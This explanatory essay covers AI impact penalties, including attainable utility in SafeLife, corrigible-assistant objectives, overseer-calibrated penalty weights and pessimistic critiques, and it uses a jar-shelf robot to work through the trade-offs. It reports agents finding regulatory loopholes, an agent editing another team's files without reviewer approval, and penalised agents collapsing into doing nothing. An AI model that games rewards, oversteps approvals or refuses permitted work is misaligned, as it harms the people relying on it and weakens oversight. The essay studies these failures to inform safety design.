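In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. SafeLife is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks across the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The agent can also disturb a moving pattern just by coming near.

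The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked places or, in one task, for removing red ones. The environment also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent. A score of zero is perfect, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

Learning Q-values for thousands of random goals would take far too long in a world this large, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary goal's reward. They did not design this reward to relate to green cells. They then used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents with and without the penalty for about five million steps.

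| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Higher reward with a penalty is unexpected, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may happen to guide learning. The size of the improvement also varies between runs. In separate experiments on the easy task, the agent earned 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects, rather than 28%.

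A much cruder penalty, based on how many cells differ from the starting state, was also tested. In the third task and the one that involved removing red cells, it preserved the green patterns better than the attainable utility penalty did, but the agent earned less reward. Little changes on its own in those tasks, so the starting state is a good baseline. When yellow cells kept appearing, an agent with the cruder penalty usually wandered about and earned no reward.

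It is still unclear how much protection a meaningless goal gives. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random compression of the view, the penalty worked well in the fourth task but only slightly reduced side effects in the other three. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, which they say surprised them. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

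These are all early results from small or simulated worlds, and none of the experiments sets a task in which removing the thing at risk earns the best score. The person in the 2019 gridworld disappears because he is in the way, and the agent's reward would be the same if he stayed. In SafeLife, the designer wanted the red cells removed. A small change to the gridworld would test the missing case by taking a point from the agent for every later near-collision with the person. Bumping into him at the start would then prevent all the rest, so the penalty would have to outweigh the points saved by removing him, instead of just a slightly longer walk.

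### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to use attainable utility where the agent can't observe the whole state, or where nobody can compute Q-values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses it in one of five separate objectives for an AI assistant that should accept correction. In order of priority, the objectives are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by attainable utility), and doing the task. The weights prevent the task from outweighing a violation of any other objective.

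The low-impact term uses the assistant's beliefs, because the true state is hidden:

D = the average, over auxiliary utilities uᵢ, of |E[uᵢ] before − E[uᵢ] after|.

"Before" and "after" refer to the probabilities the assistant assigns to the possible states before and after a step. If one of 20 utilities is the share of jars intact, crushing all ten jars changes it from 1 to 0 and adds a penalty of 0.05. If the gap between the weights is large enough, no amount of success at the task can outweigh that penalty. If none of the utilities involves jars, the penalty is zero and the low-impact objective doesn't protect them. The owner could still refuse to let the assistant use the crusher, because the highest-priority objective makes it wait for approval before it acts.

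Nayebi's proofs for the design concern corrigibility, not tasks that reward removing the thing at risk. The single-step version also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, but a shaky shelf can fall if left alone. Nayebi leaves extending the low-impact term to open-ended actions, such as those of robots or coding agents, for future work.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks:

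D(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. They also adjust λ while the agent runs. According to Overman and Bayati, weaker overseers successfully constrained a deliberately misaligned coding agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems.

The overseers can disagree about what the agent should do, but they have to score the right things. Suppose the jar robot's only overseer is the breakage log, and the default is doing nothing. On the log, doing nothing scores −2.0, padding −0.5 and crushing 0, so D is 1.5 for padding and 2.0 for crushing. Because D counts gains as well as losses, crushing gets the larger penalty even with this faulty log. But the robot's own objective is the same log, so it crushes the jars when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all three actions tie.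 Padding is never the single best action unless some overseer scores the jars themselves.

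## How heavy the penalty must be

When the log was the only check on the robot, no penalty weight made padding the single best action. A measure that treats padding as a smaller change gives the designer more choice of weight. Suppose the robot minimises logged breakages plus λD over one year, where D is 0 for doing nothing, 0.1 for padding the shelf and 1 for crushing all ten jars. These values of D are invented.

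| Action | Expected breakages | D | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Pad the shelf | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1λ |
| Crush all ten | 0 | 1 | λ |

The robot crushes the jars when λ is below about 0.56, adds padding when it is between about 0.56 and 15, and leaves the shelf alone when it is above 15.

The same algebra works for any agent with these three options. Let r₀ be the expected harm if the agent does nothing and r₁ the harm that remains after protection. Let d₁ be the impact of protection and d₂ the larger impact of removal. If removal leaves no harm and inaction has no impact, protection wins when

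r₁/(d₂ − d₁) < λ < (r₀ − r₁)/d₁.

Some λ satisfies this only if

r₁/r₀ + d₁/d₂ < 1.

The first term is the share of the original risk that remains after protection, and the second is the impact of protection divided by the impact of removal. For the jars, the sum is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. With the log as overseer, it was 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is why all three actions tied at a single weight. This is a calculation for a simple case, not a published theorem, and a real agent has far more than three options.

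The range can also shrink to nothing as the robot plans further ahead. One example uses the inaction baseline, with D as the difference in intact jars and the penalty applied once, at the end of the period.

| Years planned | Share of risk left | Padding's impact as a share of crushing's | Sum | Workable λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.08 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.26 to 1 |
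| 3 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.30 | None |

A cautious owner might start with a very heavy penalty and lower it until the robot does something. This works with the round figures, because the robot first acts when the penalty drops just below 15, and it pads the shelf. But with a four-year plan, the robot does nothing until the penalty drops just below 1.44, and then it crushes the jars.

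Counting only losses removes the upper limit on λ, because padding is then not penalised. But the lower limit can become very high. With the losses-only version of relative reachability, λ must exceed about 0.7 for a one-year plan and about 610 for a twenty-year plan, because after twenty years the baseline shelf is almost empty too.

### When the risk outgrows the penalty

With λ fixed at 5, well inside the first range, and D never above 1, the total of risk and penalty changes as follows if every risk is multiplied by k. It becomes 2k for doing nothing and 0.5k + 0.5 for padding, and it stays at 5 for crushing. Crushing has the lowest total once k exceeds 9, and doing nothing has the lowest once k falls below one third.

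Changing the number of jars changes k. Clearing the whole shelf still has a D of 1, and padding it still has a D of 0.1.

| Jars on the shelf | Do nothing | Pad | Crush all | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 5 | Do nothing |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | Pad |
| 100 | 20 | 5.5 | 5 | Crush all |

An owner who tested the robot on ten jars would have no reason to expect either of the other results. Changing the units has the same effect. If the owner starts recording losses in dollars and a jar is worth $50, k becomes 50 and the robot crushes the jars.

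The owner could divide the risk by what it would be if the robot did nothing, so that doing nothing always scores 1. The workable range of penalty weights is then about 0.28 to 7.5 for any number of jars. But somebody has to estimate the original risk correctly for every new shelf, and the robot would accept as much impact to protect three jars as to protect a hundred.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose combining a capped task score with an uncapped impact penalty. The breakage log's ceiling of zero is not enough here, because the robot's gain from crushing is measured against what would happen if it did nothing, which can be arbitrarily bad. A risk measure therefore needs a floor as well as a ceiling.

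Suppose the log stops counting at 4 breakages. The robot can then gain at most 4 by crushing the jars and incurs a penalty of 5, so it never prefers crushing to doing nothing, however many jars there are. But the cap also removes the robot's incentive to reduce large risks. With a hundred jars, the log reaches 4 whether the robot adds padding or does nothing, so padding brings no gain and adds a penalty of 0.5. The robot therefore leaves the shelf alone, and twenty jars break.

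Armstrong and Levinstein's condition is that a near-maximum score should be easy to reach, which in the terms used here means that r₁/r₀ should be small. The condition suits tasks where a modest result is good enough. They expect a low-impact AI to make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells, but killing a few cancer cells would do little to cure a patient.

An unlimited penalty is hard to arrange because some impact measures have a maximum. One of their own measures, the largest difference between two probabilities, can't exceed 1, and neither can relative reachability. With such a measure, the method depends entirely on the limit on the task score. A plain count of lost jars has no fixed maximum. It grows with the number of jars on the shelf, so the workable range of penalty weights doesn't change.

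### The inaction trap

If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent does nothing, because that is a trivial way to minimise the penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call this the "inaction trap" and show how training can lead an agent into it.

Li and Shi are interested in agents that make phone calls and handle support requests for people. Such an agent may settle a billing dispute and still be unusable because it called people outside business hours. Li and Shi therefore reward the outcome and also penalise bad actions along the way.

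In one training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, the outcome scores are all equal and the agent learns nothing from them. A penalty for bad moves still gives the attempts different scores, since some contain more bad moves than others. Early in training, this penalty may be the only signal the agent gets, and the surest way to avoid it is to do nothing.

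Li and Shi tested this on a language model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that caused an error, task success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Three kinds of training that rewarded progress without a penalty kept working in every run. When the penalty was combined with a reward for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached a perfect score. Each condition had only three runs, and the exact scores varied so much that Li and Shi report only which signals kept working.

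The jar example suggests why a beginner is especially vulnerable. Suppose a robot that is still learning pads the shelf so clumsily that it only reduces breakages from 2.0 to 1.9. The sum in the condition for a workable weight is then 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, which is above 1, so no weight makes padding the best choice. At λ = 5, the robot does better by doing nothing, and if it stops trying to pad the shelf, it never learns to do it well.

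The recipe Li and Shi recommend has several parts:

- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main signal.
- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a mere lack of progress.
- Reward the acceptable alternative to each penalised action.
- Start training with a few demonstrations of that alternative, so that the agent has something to build on.

On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer, penalising harmful commands reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent's productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so it was not simply doing less. However, this small model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable agent would still finish its work under the penalty.

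The recipe can still fail if the rules have little to do with the task. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a call led the agent to stop making risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures prevented this, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured how much useful work a penalty prevents when an agent already knows how to do the job. Two language-model agents share a code repository, and one needs a change to a file the other owns. A reviewer is supposed to approve such changes, but when the reviewer stops responding, the owner often makes the change anyway, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. In their "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks software belonging to an absent team, although a more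 careful change would suit everybody.

Without a penalty, the agents completed favours on 77.5% of the trap tasks, and 43.9% of those favours were harmful. With a penalty for harming the absent team, they completed favours on 70.5% of the tasks, and 24.1% of those were harmful. Each condition had 200 tasks, so harmful favours fell from 68 to 34 and safe ones rose from 87 to 107. The agents mostly replaced harmful favours with safe ones instead of doing fewer favours.

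The penalty also prevented some harmless help. In one task, an owner without the penalty safely changed how long a single service kept its logs, while the owner under the penalty approved of the same proposal but did not edit the file.

The penalised agents also received repeated feedback about the harm, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself. Feedback alone worked at least as well. When the agents learned which code had broken the other team's tests, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and favours rose to 87.0% of tasks. All these figures come from one model and 20 runs per condition. The comparison was between one penalty and none, so it doesn't show what a heavier penalty would do.

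### Heavier penalties and longer lists

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, varied the penalty's weight. They built simulated versions of 32 real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. A language model wrote plans, a simulator scored them, and training reinforced the highest-scoring plans. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but in the main experiment the ones it found matched 61% of the fixes regulators later made.

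Liu and colleagues then multiplied the negative terms in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. With heavier penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it eventually found about the same share of loopholes, including most of them at 20 times the original penalty.

One of the simulated regulations, on airline tickets, suggests a reason. The traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving, and the airline can confiscate the frequent-flyer miles of anyone who breaks its ticket rules. The trained model's plan included buying a cheaper ticket that connects at the real destination, skipping the last flight, taking only hand luggage and keeping the frequent-flyer account off the booking. Because the plan is designed to avoid the penalty, a heavier one should make little difference.

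The same is true of the breakage log. If each breakage counts twenty times as much, the scores become 40 for doing nothing, 10 for padding and 0 for crushing, so the robot still crushes the jars.

Liu and colleagues used language models to simulate the institutions and to judge whether a plan matched a real loophole. The judge did, however, agree with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. They ask readers to interpret the failed defences narrowly because they did not test measures such as human review or monitoring after deployment.

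The penalties in these three studies all apply to things that the designer has listed, such as destructive commands, a team's failing tests or a breach of ticket rules. An impact penalty needs no such list, and the difference affects which weights can work:

- If the list includes crushing but not padding, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. Any λ above 0.5 works, and there is no upper limit.
- If the list omits crushing, d₂ is 0 as well, and no λ works, however large.
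- A general measure penalises both, so λ has an upper and a lower limit.

A listed penalty is also much easier to apply, because a program can check whether a command deletes a database. A general measure needs a model that predicts what an action will do, as Naiff and Goel note. The results from 2026 therefore support using penalties for harms that designers can name and check for. They are weak evidence about general impact measures, which none of the three studies tested.

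### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

The penalty that Overman and Bayati use is closer to a general measure, because their overseers can object to any departure from the default action. Nobody has to guess the right λ in advance, because after each step they update it by the rule

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss measures how bad the latest result was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 steps without loss to undo the increase from a single loss of 1.

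They prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. In the first jar example λ̄ is 15. Starting from 0 with the same α and η, the limit is 0.22 after 300 steps and about 0.055 after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

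The method assumes that the default action never causes a loss, that every other action differs from the default in at least one overseer's score, and that the agent observes each loss exactly and at once. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay in observing losses adds only a term that shrinks over time, and that random errors in the observed loss can be handled similarly. They acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

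The method came close to its targets in tests. In one text-based adventure game, the target rate for avoidable ethical violations was 10% and the agent's actual rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% when unconstrained. Its average game reward was 49, compared with 54 for the unconstrained agent and 35 for one that always took the safest action. The constraint reduced performance more on programming problems. With a target of 5% for harmful patches, the agent solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% when unconstrained and 12.0% when it always submitted the default patch.

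The assumption about the default is a serious obstacle when the task is to reduce a risk, because doing nothing lets jars break. Suppose the robot receives a new shelf of ten jars every year, and its loss is the share of jars logged as broken. The average loss is 0.2 for doing nothing, 0.05 for padding and 0 for crushing.

The robot keeps padding only if the target α is exactly 0.05. If α is 0.1, padding does better than the target, so λ falls. Once λ is below 0.56, the robot starts crushing the jars. The log then shows no losses, so λ keeps falling. If α is 0.03, padding misses the target, so λ rises until it passes 15. The robot then does nothing and loses more jars, which raises λ further.

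Counting crushed jars as losses leads to a stranger result. With α at 0.1 and small adjustments, λ again drifts down while the robot pads, until eventually the robot crushes a whole shelf. That loss of 1 pushes λ back up, and the cycle repeats about every 19 years. The average loss is exactly 0.1, as the designer asked, because the robot uses up the rest of the tolerated loss by destroying the jars.

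### Doubts about practical value

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, asked other researchers why they expected so little from this line of work. Their answers are in the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

Daniel Filan doubts that anyone can measure impact without first working out most of what people value. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, alters later weather and changes when people meet, so different children are born. To ignore such changes and still count the bad ones, a measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. He suspects that designers who had such a description could teach the AI human values directly and do without the penalty. He calls this an impression rather than a firm belief.

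Victoria Krakovna's biggest concern is a similar problem. She expects that random auxiliary goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. But she thinks an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to build than a full account of them. She points to a method that learns something like an impact measure from the starting state of the world alone, with no human input. An agent that cannot perceive air molecules would also ignore them, but it might then miss a poisonous gas.

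Unpredictable effects are harder to deal with. Krakovna thinks an agent might have a reason to cause them if the penalty ignores them, as Armstrong and Levinstein's does. The easiest remedy she sees is to limit how well the agent can model the results of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

Rohin Shah's objection bears most directly on the weight. In a March 2019 newsletter, quoted in the discussion, he argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful at once. He expected a strong trade-off between the first two aims and usefulness. The jar calculation shows a small version of this trade-off. A plain count of changed jars requires no judgement about which changes are good, but once the robot plans four years ahead, no weight makes it protect the jars. Counting only losses restores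 a workable weight by treating a saved jar as a harmless change, which is a judgement about value.

Wei Dai argues that attainable utility preservation aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects, so an AI that was safe only because of this penalty could still do a lot of lesser damage. He concludes that people could not safely use it for ordinary purposes, such as inventing a better gadget, and would have to keep it for reducing the gravest risks, where smaller side effects might be worth accepting.

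*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies to some of these criticisms, arguing that critics may be faulting impact penalties for failing at things they were never meant to do. A penalty is meant to help prevent catastrophic actions, and this could be useful in several ways. That is a fair answer to the complaint that a penalty doesn't teach an AI human values, but a weaker one to Shah, because an agent that avoids catastrophe by doing nothing gives its owner a reason to lower the penalty's weight.

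Paul Christiano raises a different worry, that disaster may come gradually, as AI makes the world change faster than people can understand or steer. People would then want AI systems to help them negotiate, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which would involve large changes. He sees no obvious sense in which the terrible outcomes have more impact than the intended ones.

Turner lists competition among his reasons for pessimism. Safety measures take time and computing power, so developers are under pressure to cut corners. He fears that the first developer to make a powerful agent too aggressive, or to drop the penalty altogether, could cause the catastrophe. In the first jar example, an owner who sets λ at 20 has a robot that does nothing, so he will want to lower λ. The robot then pads the shelf the same way at every λ from just under 15 down to 0.56, so he gets no warning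 from its behaviour before it starts crushing jars.
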